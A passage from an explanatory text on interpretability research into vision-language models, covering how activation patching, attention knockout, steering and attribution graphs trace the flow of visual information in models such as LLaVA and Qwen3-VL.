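The alternatives to noise are also limited, because patching can detect only what differs between two runs. If both pictures show an animal on grass, a component that represents grass will have similar values in both, so swapping those values will change very little, even if the model relies on that component.

Basu and colleagues changed the question while keeping the picture the same. For a photograph of the Space Needle, the clean question was "Which city is this building located in?", with the answer "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model could answer without the picture. They then restored the clean outputs of attention layers and MLPs and measured the rise in the probability of "Seattle", which is the numerator of the recovery score.

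This avoids the noise but cannot be used to study the visual tokens. They come before the question, so their activations are identical in both runs, and copying them changes nothing. For this reason, *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which also compares prompts that differ in one word, leaves out all positions before that word.

Researchers can also patch between runs that differ only in the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs one picture of an object in an unusual colour with two prompts, one asking for the colour in the picture and the other for the colour such objects normally have. Patching between these runs identifies components that help determine whether the model uses the picture or its prior knowledge.

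### Early layers and the last visual tokens

In LLaVA-7B, Basu and colleagues found the largest effects in the MLPs of layers 1 to 4, at the words that referred to the picture. They ran a similar experiment on Vicuna, LLaVA's text-only counterpart, using questions that named the subject instead of showing it, and found that the important MLPs were in layers 4 to 7. They had to restore about five layers together to see an effect in Vicuna, while a single layer could be enough in LLaVA.

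They interpret this as LLaVA retrieving facts from its weights earlier than Vicuna does. The corruption could also explain at least some of the effect, because the two LLaVA runs differ in their words, and a model first processes those words in its early layers. Restoring an early MLP's output may bring back "Seattle" partly by undoing the change from "this building" to "Taj Mahal". The later test of editing these MLPs is part of the debate about where models store facts.

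Questions that added a condition gave a different pattern. For "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006", effects at the words stating the condition appeared in both early and middle layers, and the researchers had to restore at least six layers together to see any effect.

Because patching could not show which visual tokens mattered, Basu and colleagues calculated *attention contributions*. For each pair of positions, this measure takes the vector that every head copies from one to the other, scaled by its attention, and adds these vectors up:

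contribution from j to i = Σ (attention from i to j) · (value vector at j) · (output matrix), summed over heads

The words that referred to the picture received their largest contributions in the first attention layer, from about the last 36 of the 576 visual tokens. Basu and colleagues suggested that these tokens might summarise the image. In layers 16 and 17, attention carried information from those words to the end of the question.

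A large contribution means that a head copied a large vector, but the answer may not depend on that vector. The last visual tokens are also closest to the question, and language models often attend strongly to nearby positions.

### Blocking the proposed route

Neo and colleagues used attention knockout to test the idea of a summary. Before softmax turns a head's scores into fractions, the researcher adds −∞ to the score for each blocked connection. That connection's fraction becomes zero and the others grow to keep the total at 1, so knockout also strengthens the remaining sources of information. For example, if the final position put 0.5 of its attention on an object, 0.3 on the question and 0.2 on everything else, blocking the object would change the other two figures to 0.6 and 0.4.

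The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 on the 100 hand-picked photographs with questions from their ablation study. They started each answer with "It is a" and checked whether the model still produced the right next word. In the table, 1.00 means blocking had no effect, and 0.00 would mean every answer became wrong.

| Connection blocked | Layers 1–10 | Layers 15–24 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the object and adjacent tokens to the final position | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
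| From all other visual tokens to the final position | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| From the rest of the picture to its last row of tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Blocking the final position from accessing the object's tokens hurt LLaVA's performance, mostly in the middle and later layers. Preventing the last row of image tokens from collecting information had no effect. Neo and colleagues concluded that LLaVA draws information about the object directly from the object's tokens, without first summarising the image in the last row.

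Besides using different methods, the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Basu and colleagues asked for facts that are not in the picture, such as the city where a building stands, while Neo and colleagues asked only for the name of a visible object. A model might need to gather information in the question to recall a fact, but not to name a visible object.

The two studies also tested different kinds of summary. Basu and colleagues found the large contributions in the backbone's first attention layer, before the visual tokens have exchanged any information inside the backbone. A summary in the last tokens would therefore have to come from the image encoder. Neo and colleagues blocked attention only inside the backbone, which would leave such a summary intact. The last 36 tokens also include half of the second-to-last row, which the knockout did not cover.

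Neo and colleagues' ablations are better evidence against the idea that the encoder supplies a summary, at least for naming objects. When they replaced the object's tokens before the backbone, LLaVA often failed to name the object, even though most of the last row was usually intact. A researcher could test the idea for factual questions by replacing the last 36 tokens with an average.

LLaVA kept two-thirds of its performance (0.67 in the table) even when the final position could not attend to the object or its surroundings in any layer. Some information about the object must have reached the answer by another route, such as through the words of the question or visual tokens elsewhere in the picture.

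### A route through the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), found that visual information reaches the answer mainly through the question. They tested four LLaVA models on six kinds of question, including choices between two attributes, comparisons of objects and questions about position. They used attention knockout, blocking connections in nine neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

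In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, the picture influenced the processing of the question in two stages. Blocking the question's access to the picture in about the first five layers lowered the probability of the answer by around 60% on average. Most of this drop came from blocking patches that did not show the objects in the question. Blocking access around layer 10 caused another drop, averaging about 21% for four of the six kinds of question. At this stage, the patches showing the relevant objects were more important.

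In the middle layers, information then moved from the question to the final position. Blocking that step reduced the probability by up to about 30%. Blocking the direct connection from the picture to the final position usually had very little effect.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model first adds general information about the scene to the question, then details of the relevant objects. The early drop fits Basu and colleagues' finding that the early layers matter.

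The percentages in this study are not directly comparable with those of Neo and colleagues. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.90, a 60% reduction leaves 0.36, and the model would still give the same answer if no other word had a higher probability.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the final position. The correct answer, starting with a lowercase letter, first became likely around the middle of the network. In later layers, its probability fell and that of the capitalised form rose. This suggests that a model that outputs "Yellow" may have computed "yellow" many layers earlier.

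### When the route depends on the task

Knockout shows whether a model can work without a connection, which may differ from what the model does when the connection is available. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined knockout with patching between two runs with the same question but different pictures.

The researchers tested three tasks: naming an object, giving its position relative to another object, and giving its position in the picture. Some pictures contained simple coloured shapes and others were photographs. For left-or-right questions about photographs, they mirrored the image to reverse the correct answer. They used only pairs of pictures for which the model answered correctly both times.

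In one experiment, researchers ran Qwen3-VL-4B on picture A but replaced the activations at the question's words, in every layer, with those from a run on picture B. The visual tokens still came from A. If the model normally reads the answer from the question's words, it should now give the answer for B. The table shows how often it gave that answer.

| Task | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
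| Name the object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Give its position relative to another object | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Give its position in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

Visual information took a direct route from the visual tokens when the model named objects, but passed through the question when it judged relations. The route for locating a single object depended on the kind of picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a busy photograph the model may first have to identify which object the question refers to. The larger 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL showed the same general pattern.

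Layer-by-layer patching showed that, during questions about relations, visual information moves from the visual tokens to the question tokens by the middle layers. In the early layers, swapping the visual tokens' activations changed the answer. From the middle layers on, swapping them had no effect, but swapping the question tokens' activations changed the answer.

Listing the permitted answers in the prompt could also change the route, making shape naming rely much more on the question's words. Paraphrasing a question without changing the task or the answer format had no such effect. The effect of listing answers may partly explain why the knockout studies disagree, because three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types offered two options, such as "wood or metal", while Neo and colleagues' questions offered none.

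*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) gives further evidence for a direct route. It swaps activations between runs on different pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. In nine VLMs, swapping only the text positions changed 0 to 2% of the answers, while swapping only the visual tokens produced most of the full effect. The paper swapped activations at only one layer, though, so it could miss information that moved into the text positions after that layer.

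The question about the man's shirt involves both a colour and a relation, because the model has to find the shirt the man is wearing. These results do not show which route LLaVA takes to answer it.

### A backup route that knockout can hide

When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, the model still named every shape correctly, and its accuracy on objects in photographs rose by 1.4 percentage points. Patching had shown that the answer followed the visual tokens almost every time, but someone with only the knockout results would conclude that the direct route was unimportant for naming objects.

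This seems to happen because the activations at the question's words also hold the answer, but the model usually follows the visual tokens when the two disagree. To test this, the researchers gave the model an image of pure noise and inserted the question's activations from a run with the real picture. The model then correctly named all the shapes and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. The question's activations made up almost completely for the missing visual information, whereas McGrath and colleagues had found that later layers of a text-only model partly compensate for a missing layer.

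The same experiment showed that recovery scores can understate how much information the question's words hold. For the position of a single shape, the average score was only 0.08, even though the correct answer always ranked highest among the four permitted ones (top, bottom, left and right). The score was low because it was based on the probability of one word, and most of the probability went to "center", which the model answered for 399 of the 400 pictures.

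LLaVA-1.5-7B fits this account less well. Its patching results broadly resembled Qwen's, with object names following the direct route. But blocking the question's access to the picture reduced the model's accuracy on shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no picture, while blocking the direct route reduced it by only 0.5 points. Perhaps removing so many connections disrupted the question's activations generally, leaving the model unable to use information from either route. Or the final position may need something from the question to find the shape, even though the shape's name does not pass through the question.

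The researchers neither patched nor blocked the special tokens that mark the boundaries of the image and of the user's message, so some of the information flow described as "direct" may have passed through those tokens.

### Drawing a box around an object

Giving the coordinates of a box around an object is much harder than saying the object is on the left. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) studied the harder task, which they call localization, along with naming the objects in a picture. They used two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL3.5-8B, a newer VLM that encodes the whole image and enlarged sections of it.

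Each box's score is its overlap with the correct box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The figures below average the success rates at overlap thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Change to the visual tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 72.6% |
| Replace the object's tokens with an average | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Shuffle the tokens within the object | 35.3% | 37.7% |
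| Shuffle all the tokens | 1.9% | 4.7% |

Shuffling the tokens within the object made no difference to LLaVA. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also enlarged objects by copying random tokens from inside an object into the area around it. The models drew larger boxes to match, even though a copied token might put part of an eye below a mouth. The researchers conclude that the object's tokens act as a container, meaning that the model draws its box around the area they fill and largely ignores how they are arranged inside it.

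The shuffling results support this conclusion much better for LLaVA than for InternVL, whose success rate fell by almost half. Naming objects depended far less on layout. Shuffling the whole picture lowered InternVL's accuracy on that task by only 2 points and raised LLaVA-7B's by 4.

To find the attention heads involved, the researchers patched between each original photograph and a copy from which they had removed the object and filled in the background. They copied one head's activations at a time, at all the positions of the prompt, from the original run into the run without the object. A box consists of several tokens, so they measured perplexity on the correct answer, ignoring brackets and other predictable symbols:

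mediation fraction = (P_removed − P_patched) / (P_removed − P_original)

This is the recovery score computed with perplexity instead of probability. If perplexity is 10 without the object, 2 with it and 6 after the patch, the score is (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5.

Across 50 images, only a few heads had a large effect. Most were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. Basu and colleagues found their largest effects in much earlier layers, but they patched different parts of LLaVA and changed the question instead of the image, so the results do not conflict. Some heads, especially in InternVL, had negative scores, meaning that restoring them made the correct answer less likely.

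Setting the highest-scoring heads to zero hurt localization far more than removing the same number of low-scoring heads. This confirmation is useful because a head can carry enough information to restore an answer without being necessary for it.

Removing the heads that mattered most for naming objects also damaged localization. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this, along with the order in which layers affected the two tasks, as evidence that the model first identifies an object and then determines its extent. They describe the heads for the two tasks as largely distinct, since the top ten for each task in LLaVA had only two in common.

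The overlap is larger further down the ranking. In LLaVA-7B, 20 heads were in the top 50 for both tasks. Two random sets of 50 from its 1,024 heads would share two or three. Removing the naming heads therefore also removes many of the localization heads, which would harm localization even if the model did both tasks at the same time.

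## Redirecting attention and reconstructing a whole computation

If a researcher added 100 to the logit for "Blue", LLaVA would say the man's shirt was blue whatever the picture showed. The researcher would control the answer but learn nothing about how the model normally arrives at "Yellow". Control requires only that a change inside the model predictably alters the answer. A mechanism is the series of steps by which the model reaches its answer when nobody interferes.

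A June 2026 study of Qwen3-VL-8B found attention heads that can control which part of a picture the model describes. A second study, in November, worked out what many of those heads do within a longer computation.

### Redirecting attention to a comic panel

Gandikota and Bau used strips of six comic panels, because it is easy to tell which panel an answer describes. They first looked for a direction in the residual stream that sets the reading order. They asked the model about panels with and without the instruction "Read the comic in reverse", averaged the difference in activations, and added it to ordinary runs at one layer at a time. In layers 20 to 28, this made the model count panels from the right.

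They then built a direction for each of the 720 possible orders of six panels. The direction for reading in reverse worked in 91.3% of cases, but the other 719 had much weaker effects. The model can easily answer questions about any single panel, so they concluded that it must select panels in some other way and examined the attention heads next.

To find the relevant heads, they asked about each panel in turn and recorded how much attention each head paid to every panel from the last position of the prompt:

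gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

Here A_kj is the head's total attention to panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on whichever panel the question names scores 0.6, while one that follows the question just as closely but gives that panel only 0.01 of its attention scores 0.01. Gandikota and Bau called the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of the model's 1,152, "gaze heads".

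A high gaze score shows only that a head's attention follows the question. To test whether that attention affects the answer, they changed the attention scores before softmax. For each gaze head, they added a number δ to the scores of the visual tokens in a target panel and subtracted δ from those in the other five. A δ of 2 would multiply the attention on the target panel, relative to any other panel, by e⁴, or about 55. They set δ to infinity, which removes all attention to the other panels. They left text token scores unchanged.

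They tested this on 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn. They asked the model for the main event in the strip, without mentioning a panel. Claude Sonnet then judged which panel the answer fitted best. Random guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time.

| Heads redirected | Answers that described the target panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 random other heads | 14.6% |
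| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Redirecting every head made the answers incoherent, which the judge counted as failures. Redirecting only the top five gaze heads succeeded in 36% of cases.

Gandikota and Bau could also change the target while the model was writing. When they switched panels every 50 tokens, the model described the panels in an order that closely followed their schedule (a rank correlation of 0.87). In one run, the model numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on while describing the panels in a different order, so the numbering apparently doesn't depend on these heads. The method also worked on ordinary photographs from COCO, where the model named the target object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads.

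Redirecting attention worked less well in some other VLMs. The best success rates were between 62% and 69% in Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5, but only 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may develop only in models whose image encoder was trained together with the backbone, unlike those of LLaVA and Bunny. The contrast between Ovis and Bunny is suggestive because both start from the same encoder, but the models also differ in size.

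This is strong evidence that redirecting these heads can control Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. It does not show how the model chooses a panel when nobody redirects its heads, or that the model needs these particular heads to do so. Two other sets of heads, which earlier researchers had selected by different criteria, also steered the answers well above chance, although less reliably. Only 13 heads ranked in the top 100 by all three criteria.

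### Steering with vectors taken from text

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took such vectors from text-only language models and added them to VLMs built on those models:

h → h + α · v

In a first demonstration, researchers gave PaliGemma2-10B, a Google VLM, a plain yellow-orange image. They took the direction of a "red" feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only Gemma-2-9B and added it, scaled by a factor α, to PaliGemma2-10B's visual tokens at layer 20. As they increased α, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

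For harder tasks, their best method was simpler. They wrote sentences that each contained a word expressing a concept, such as a spatial relation or a number. They then computed v by subtracting the average activation of the other words from that of the concept words. They chose the layer and the strength α using 500 to 600 questions and tested these choices on 150 others.

The spatial vector raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on questions about spatial relations from 76.0% to 83.3%, or 11 more correct answers. The largest improvement in counting on the same benchmark was 3.3 points, or five answers. These are the best results from several methods and choices of token, so luck may account for some of the gain. When written instructions replaced the vector, even the best of 30 prompts lowered PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on spatial relations by 2 points.

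Better evidence comes from five other sets of questions, on which Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength they had already chosen. The improvement averaged 7.6 points across three VLMs, compared with 1.0 for prompting. The largest improvement was on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, where adding the counting vector raised the accuracy of Idefics3-8B, another open VLM, from 59.8% to 94.0%. On Super-CLEVR, a harder set, the same model improved only from 66.5% to 68.5%.

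The counting vector contains no information about any particular picture, so it can't supply the number of objects. If adding it raises accuracy by 34 points, the model must already have had most of what it needed to count them. The result doesn't show which step had been failing. The vector might help the model separate the objects, or it might only make the model more likely to output a number it has already computed. Its effect may not be specific to counting either, since a vector for object attributes also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations.

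### Making each explanation predict a different letter

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-VL-8B selects where its gaze heads attend. They gave the model strips of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They began the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to compute the letter while processing the colon.

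They then copied activations from one run (the source) into another (the target), which had a different picture and a different question. The following pair is an example.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target run | Star, A | Circle, B | Heart, C | Square, D | Star |
| Source run | Square, E | Heart, F | Circle, G | Star, H | Heart |

Without any patch, the target run gives A and the source run gives F. After a patch, the target's answer shows what kind of information the copied activation carried.

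| What the copied activation carries | Target run's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | A |
| The source's finished answer | F |
| The location of the source's answer, panel 2 | B |
| The source's request for a heart | C |
| The source's layout, with the star in panel 4 | D |

If both runs had used the same picture, copying the request for a heart and copying the heart's location would have led to the same letter. Changing the picture as well makes it possible to tell which of the two was copied.

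The researchers first copied the whole residual stream at the colon, one layer at a time, and found that the activation there holds a location before it holds a letter. Up to layer 20, the target gave its own answer in at least 99.6% of cases. In layers 23 to 29, it tended to give the letter at the source's location (B in the example), most often at layer 24 (78.6% of cases). From layer 30, it gave the source's own letter in at least 95% of cases.

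### From a shape to a letter

To find the heads responsible, Gandikota and colleagues ranked all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of runs, used 100 more pairs to decide how many heads to keep, and measured the results on another 500. For comparison, they patched random heads from the same layers. They identified three steps.

1. At the word "star", 16 *binding heads* in layers 15 to 21 match the requested shape to the picture and work out which panel contains it. Copying their outputs from the source made the target give the letter at the source's location (B) in 85.9% of cases. With random heads, this happened in at most 0.1%.
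2. At the colon, 16 *relay heads* copy the location from the earlier words, mainly from "star". When these heads received the source's values, the target answered B in 87.5% of cases.
3. Also at the colon, 32 *gaze heads* use the location to attend to the right panel and bring back its letter. Copying their queries from the source gave B in 74.0% of cases, compared with none for random heads.

The researchers also separated the information that the binding heads combine. When they copied the queries of eight heads at "star", the target gave the letter in its own heart (C) in 81.0% of cases, which shows that the queries carry the request. When eight heads used the keys from the source's picture, the target answered as if its star were where the source's star was (D) in 83.1% of cases, so the keys carry the layout. Changing both queries and keys moved the location (B) in 95.0% of cases.

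The gaze heads retrieve the content at the location that the binding heads supply. When the gaze heads received the source's image values but kept their own queries and keys, the target gave the source's letter from panel 1 (E in the example) in 93.7% of cases. The same change to the binding heads left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases.

This combines the two routes that earlier patching and knockout studies disagreed about. In this task, the location travels through the words of the question, but the letter usually goes directly from the visual tokens to the final position.

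When the answer is a word, a further step determines its language. Gandikota and colleagues asked the model about coloured shapes in English, German, French and Chinese. When they copied the gaze heads' outputs from a run with a different picture and language, the model named the other picture's shape in 82.0% of cases, but always in the language of its own question. When they instead copied the outputs of 16 *language heads* in layers 19 to 35, the model still named the right shape, but in the other language, in 95.3% of cases. The gaze heads therefore return something like a concept, which the language heads and the last MLPs turn into a word.

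### Keeping its place in a list

When several panels contain the requested shape, the model also has to keep track of which letters it has already written. It has to work this out again for each letter from the text so far, because what a layer computes at one position can reach later positions only in higher layers. A counter updated after each letter would soon run out of layers.

Gandikota and colleagues tested three possible forms of this record of progress. In the source run, the model had written letters from panels 2 and 4 of a six-panel strip, each followed by a comma. In the target run, the matching shapes were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model had written nothing yet. The researchers copied the activation at the last comma in the source run to the colon in the target run.

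| What the comma's activation records | Where the target should start |
|---|---|
| Two answers are done | Panel 3 |
| Panels 2 and 4 are done | Panel 1 |
| The list is done up to panel 4 | Panel 6 |

When the researchers copied the comma's activation from layers 13 to 18, the target started at panel 3 in 78% to 91% of cases. When they copied it from layer 20, the target started at panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. At layers 20 and 21, it almost never started at panel 1. The comma's activation thus encodes a count in the earlier layers and a position in the picture in the later ones. The researchers call this position the cursor.

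The binding heads also set the cursor by matching each letter the model has written to its panel. To test this, the researchers gave these heads the keys from a picture in which the last letter was one panel further to the right. The model then skipped a panel it should have listed in 84.2% of cases, but never did so when they changed random heads instead. The cursor marks the panel rather than the letter. When the next matching panel contained the letter the model had just written, the model wrote that letter again in 95.8% of lists.

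The model then usually selects the nearest unlisted matching panel after the cursor, or stops if none are left. The researchers traced this choice to layers 20 to 25 but could not attribute it to a small set of heads. They can predict and change the choice, but they have not broken it down into parts as they did for binding.

### What the mechanism leaves open

The heads in this account are sufficient to change the answer, but they are often not necessary for a correct one. When the researchers blocked the gaze heads' attention to the picture, 88.2% of answers were still correct. This was because the positions between "star" and the colon had already read the letter, and the colon could get it from them, not because another set of heads at the colon had taken over. When the researchers blocked this second route as well, only 2.6% of answers were correct.

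Binding is also spread across more than the 16 heads. Blocking attention from the shape word to the picture in those heads and two related ones left 84.9% of answers correct, while blocking it in every head left 40.4% correct.

The task is also narrow. When the panels contained three-letter words instead of letters, the binding and relay heads worked much as before, but the 32 gaze heads mostly brought back only the first letter. When only these heads and the shape word could attend to the picture, the model wrote the whole word in 16.1% of cases, so reading a word evidently requires other heads as well.

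Some evidence suggests that the account applies outside these strips. The binding, relay and gaze heads appeared in Qwen3-VL models of every size from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. When a model listed the objects in COCO photographs, blocking the comma's attention to the object just described made the model name that object again in 79.6% of cases.

The November results narrow the role of the gaze heads found in June. In the strip task, the model selects a location earlier in the computation, and the gaze heads then direct attention to it. When the researchers patched in a new location through the binding heads but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model still gave the target's original answer in 98.4% of cases. The earlier intervention on the gaze heads determined what the model described because it overwrote the selected location just before the model used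 it.

The two sets of gaze heads also differ. Of the 32 heads in the November set, 23 were in the earlier top 100. In the strip task, copying the smaller set's queries moved the answer in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for all 100 earlier heads. Gandikota and colleagues had selected heads by their effect on the answer, whereas the gaze score measures where a head attends. They also point out that describing a comic requires information about colours, objects and mood. When the answer was a shape or an object instead of a letter, they found partly different heads.

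Attending to the right place does not guarantee a correct answer. In an early version of the task that used all 26 letters, the model was wrong about 2% of the time, and most of its errors were letters that did not appear in the picture, such as O for Q. In 97.6% of those cases, the earlier gaze heads were attending mainly to the correct panel.

### The same task in pictures and in text

A mechanism can also be described as a circuit, a small set of connected components that is enough to perform a task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used circuits to investigate why VLMs are often better at a task in text than at the same task with a picture. For example, a model may count the word "banana" in a list more accurately than bananas in an image. They compared five such tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

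To build a circuit, they estimated how much each attention head and MLP neuron mattered at each position. They measured the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, and asked how it would change if the component's activation came from a prompt for which the wrong answer was right. Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

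effect ≈ |(a′ − a) · gradient|

Here a is the component's activation for the original prompt, a′ is its activation for the other one, and the gradient is that of the logit gap. The researchers kept the highest-scoring components, replaced all the others with their activations from the other prompt, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (g_circuit − g_none) / (g_full − g_none)

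The three values are the logit gap with only the circuit intact, with every component replaced, and in the full model. The formula has the same form as the recovery score in activation patching. Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit with a score above 0.8. For text tasks, it contained 7% of the components on average, and for picture tasks, 15%.

To compare two circuits, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so they corrected the result using random sets of the same sizes:

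corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

If two circuits overlap by 28% and random sets overlap by 10%, the corrected overlap is (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 20%. The researchers also swapped parts of the circuits between the text and picture versions and measured faithfulness again.

| Positions | Corrected overlap | Result of swapping the components |
|---|---|---|
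| The picture, or the text that replaces it | Close to 0% | Faithfulness fell to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The final position | 38% | Little change |

The circuits shared 18% of their components on average. But at the question and the final position, components from one circuit could largely replace those in the other. The main functional difference was in how the model processed the picture or its text equivalent.

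The swapping results also make the overlap figures harder to interpret. If either set of question components works for both versions of a task, the overlap may be low partly because the scoring method picked one of several adequate sets for each version. Whether a task has a single circuit is a separate question.

### Moving late activations to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues then tried to use these findings to improve the models. They found that visual tokens become more similar to the corresponding text tokens in later layers. By then, much of the information has already moved to the question and final positions. They suspected that the visual tokens reach a usable form too late.

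To test this, they ran the model on a picture and saved the visual tokens' activations from a later layer. They then ran it again with those activations inserted into an earlier layer, a technique called back-patching. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text.

The improvement varied widely. Pixtral's accuracy on judging the mood of a scene rose by 17.8 points, about a quarter of the total gain across the 15 combinations of model and task. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on facts about people and landmarks rose by only 0.3 points. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and chose the best one, which can make a method look more effective than it is.

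Back-patching gives the model extra processing as well as more text-like visual tokens. To separate the two effects, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text versions of the tasks and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but the models were already better at the text versions, so they had less room to improve. Back-patching also left about two-thirds of the gap, so late alignment is at most part of the reason for it.

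### Building an attribution graph

In the shapes-and-letters study, the researchers had to guess what information the model might use and design a pair of pictures for each possibility. Circuit tracing instead starts from a single prompt and maps the features that contributed to the answer. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) adapted it to Gemma-3-4B, a Google VLM with a 34-layer backbone, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*.

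They first trained a transcoder for each MLP in the backbone. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing a single activation:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc))

predicted output = W_dec · z + b_dec

TopK keeps the strongest features, here 48, and sets the rest to zero. Each layer's transcoder had tens of thousands of features or more. Because the transcoder performs roughly the same calculation as the MLP, researchers can replace the MLP with it and follow the computation through features that a person may be able to label.

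They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output:

contribution from s to t = a_s · w_st

Here a_s is the activation of feature s, and w_st measures how strongly feature s affects feature t through the connections between them. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Mars" feature, it adds 2 to the "Mars" feature's input. The network of features and contributions is called an attribution graph.

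The contributions add up exactly because the researchers hold every attention pattern and normalisation factor at its value for that prompt, which makes the connections between features linear. Each graph describes only one prompt, so a different picture requires a new graph. Computing the graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100 processor, and identifying what roughly 1,000 of its features responded to took another 20 hours of processor time. People then had to group similar features to make a simpler diagram.

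Yang and colleagues tested some circuits by changing their features. For a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", they suppressed visual features of Mars in the middle layers and activated features from the circuit for a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to ones related to Earth. They ran these tests on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the results by inspection, so the evidence that the original model uses the same circuits is indirect.

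### Why the model counted five fingers

One graph concerned a picture of a hand with six fingers. Given the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered 5. The graph contained a direct path from the visual tokens to features that combined the appearance of a hand with the number five, and from there to the token "5". Yang and colleagues found no feature for the number six or a group of six objects. The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 1 and 7.

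This suggests that the model recognised a hand and gave the usual number of fingers without counting them. Elsewhere, the researchers had found features that respond to groups of three objects, so the backbone can represent at least some counts.

The graph does not establish why the sixth finger had no effect. The paper's supplement says the image encoder probably did not represent the finger clearly enough, though the backbone may have ignored it. The main text attributes the failure to both the encoder and competition between features in the backbone. It also describes features for "6" as suppressed, which is hard to reconcile with the supplement's finding that there were none. Researchers could test the encoder explanation by training a probe to distinguish five-fingered from six-fingered hands using only the visual tokens.

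### What an attribution graph leaves out

Attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4B omit several parts of the computation.

- The image encoder lies outside the graph, which begins with the 256 visual tokens that the encoder supplies. Yang and colleagues used maps of the encoder's attention to help label visual features, but these maps often failed to pick out the relevant part of the picture.
- The transcoders do not reproduce the MLPs perfectly. The graph includes the difference as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. The researchers plot the share of the variation that the transcoders miss in each layer but do not convert it into an overall figure for a graph.
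- The graph takes the attention patterns as given. It can show that a head carried information from one position to another but not why the head attended there.
- The researchers added features only until they accounted for 80% of the calculated influence on the output, and connections until they accounted for 98%. The final diagram is simpler still.

Fixing the attention patterns would leave out an important part of the shapes-and-letters task. If the question asks about a star and the star is in panel 1 with the letter A, an attribution graph could show the A moving from that panel to the answer. But it would take the match between the word "star" and panel 1 as given, because the queries and keys of the binding heads compute that match.

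Researchers therefore can't use a single percentage to measure how much of the model a graph explains. The 80% threshold applies to influence within the graph, which leaves out the encoder and holds the attention patterns fixed. Error nodes, which explain nothing, can also count towards the threshold.

### Heads for counting dots

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, regard a complete circuit for a large VLM as out of reach because of the model's size and its many backup heads, so they looked for the heads that matter most for counting in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They patched between pictures that differed in the number of black dots but otherwise had the same layout, and found that 43 of the model's 784 heads had an appreciable effect.

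Before layer 15, replacing the visual tokens' activations could change the count. Between layers 15 and 22, information about the count moved to the last position of the prompt. Replacing the activations of the question's words had little effect at any layer. Some important heads, in the middle layers, attended to the dots, and their outputs decoded to number words. Others, in later layers, attended little to the picture and seemed to gather information about the count that earlier layers had extracted.

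Counting also shared heads with other tasks. Che and colleagues ablated each head in turn and listed the 20 that mattered most for each task. The lists for counting and for tasks that require more reasoning overlapped by more than 33% (the heads in both lists divided by the heads in either), which means they had at least ten heads in common.

They then trained the model on 8,000 simple pictures of dots and polygons, and added two measures aimed at the heads they had identified. Accuracy at counting objects in realistic generated images rose from 73.5% to 84.8%, and the average score on three broader visual tests rose by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning on the same pictures without the two measures produced more than half of the first gain and about two-thirds of the second, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing which heads do the counting.

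## Editing the weights, and whether a successful edit shows where knowledge is stored

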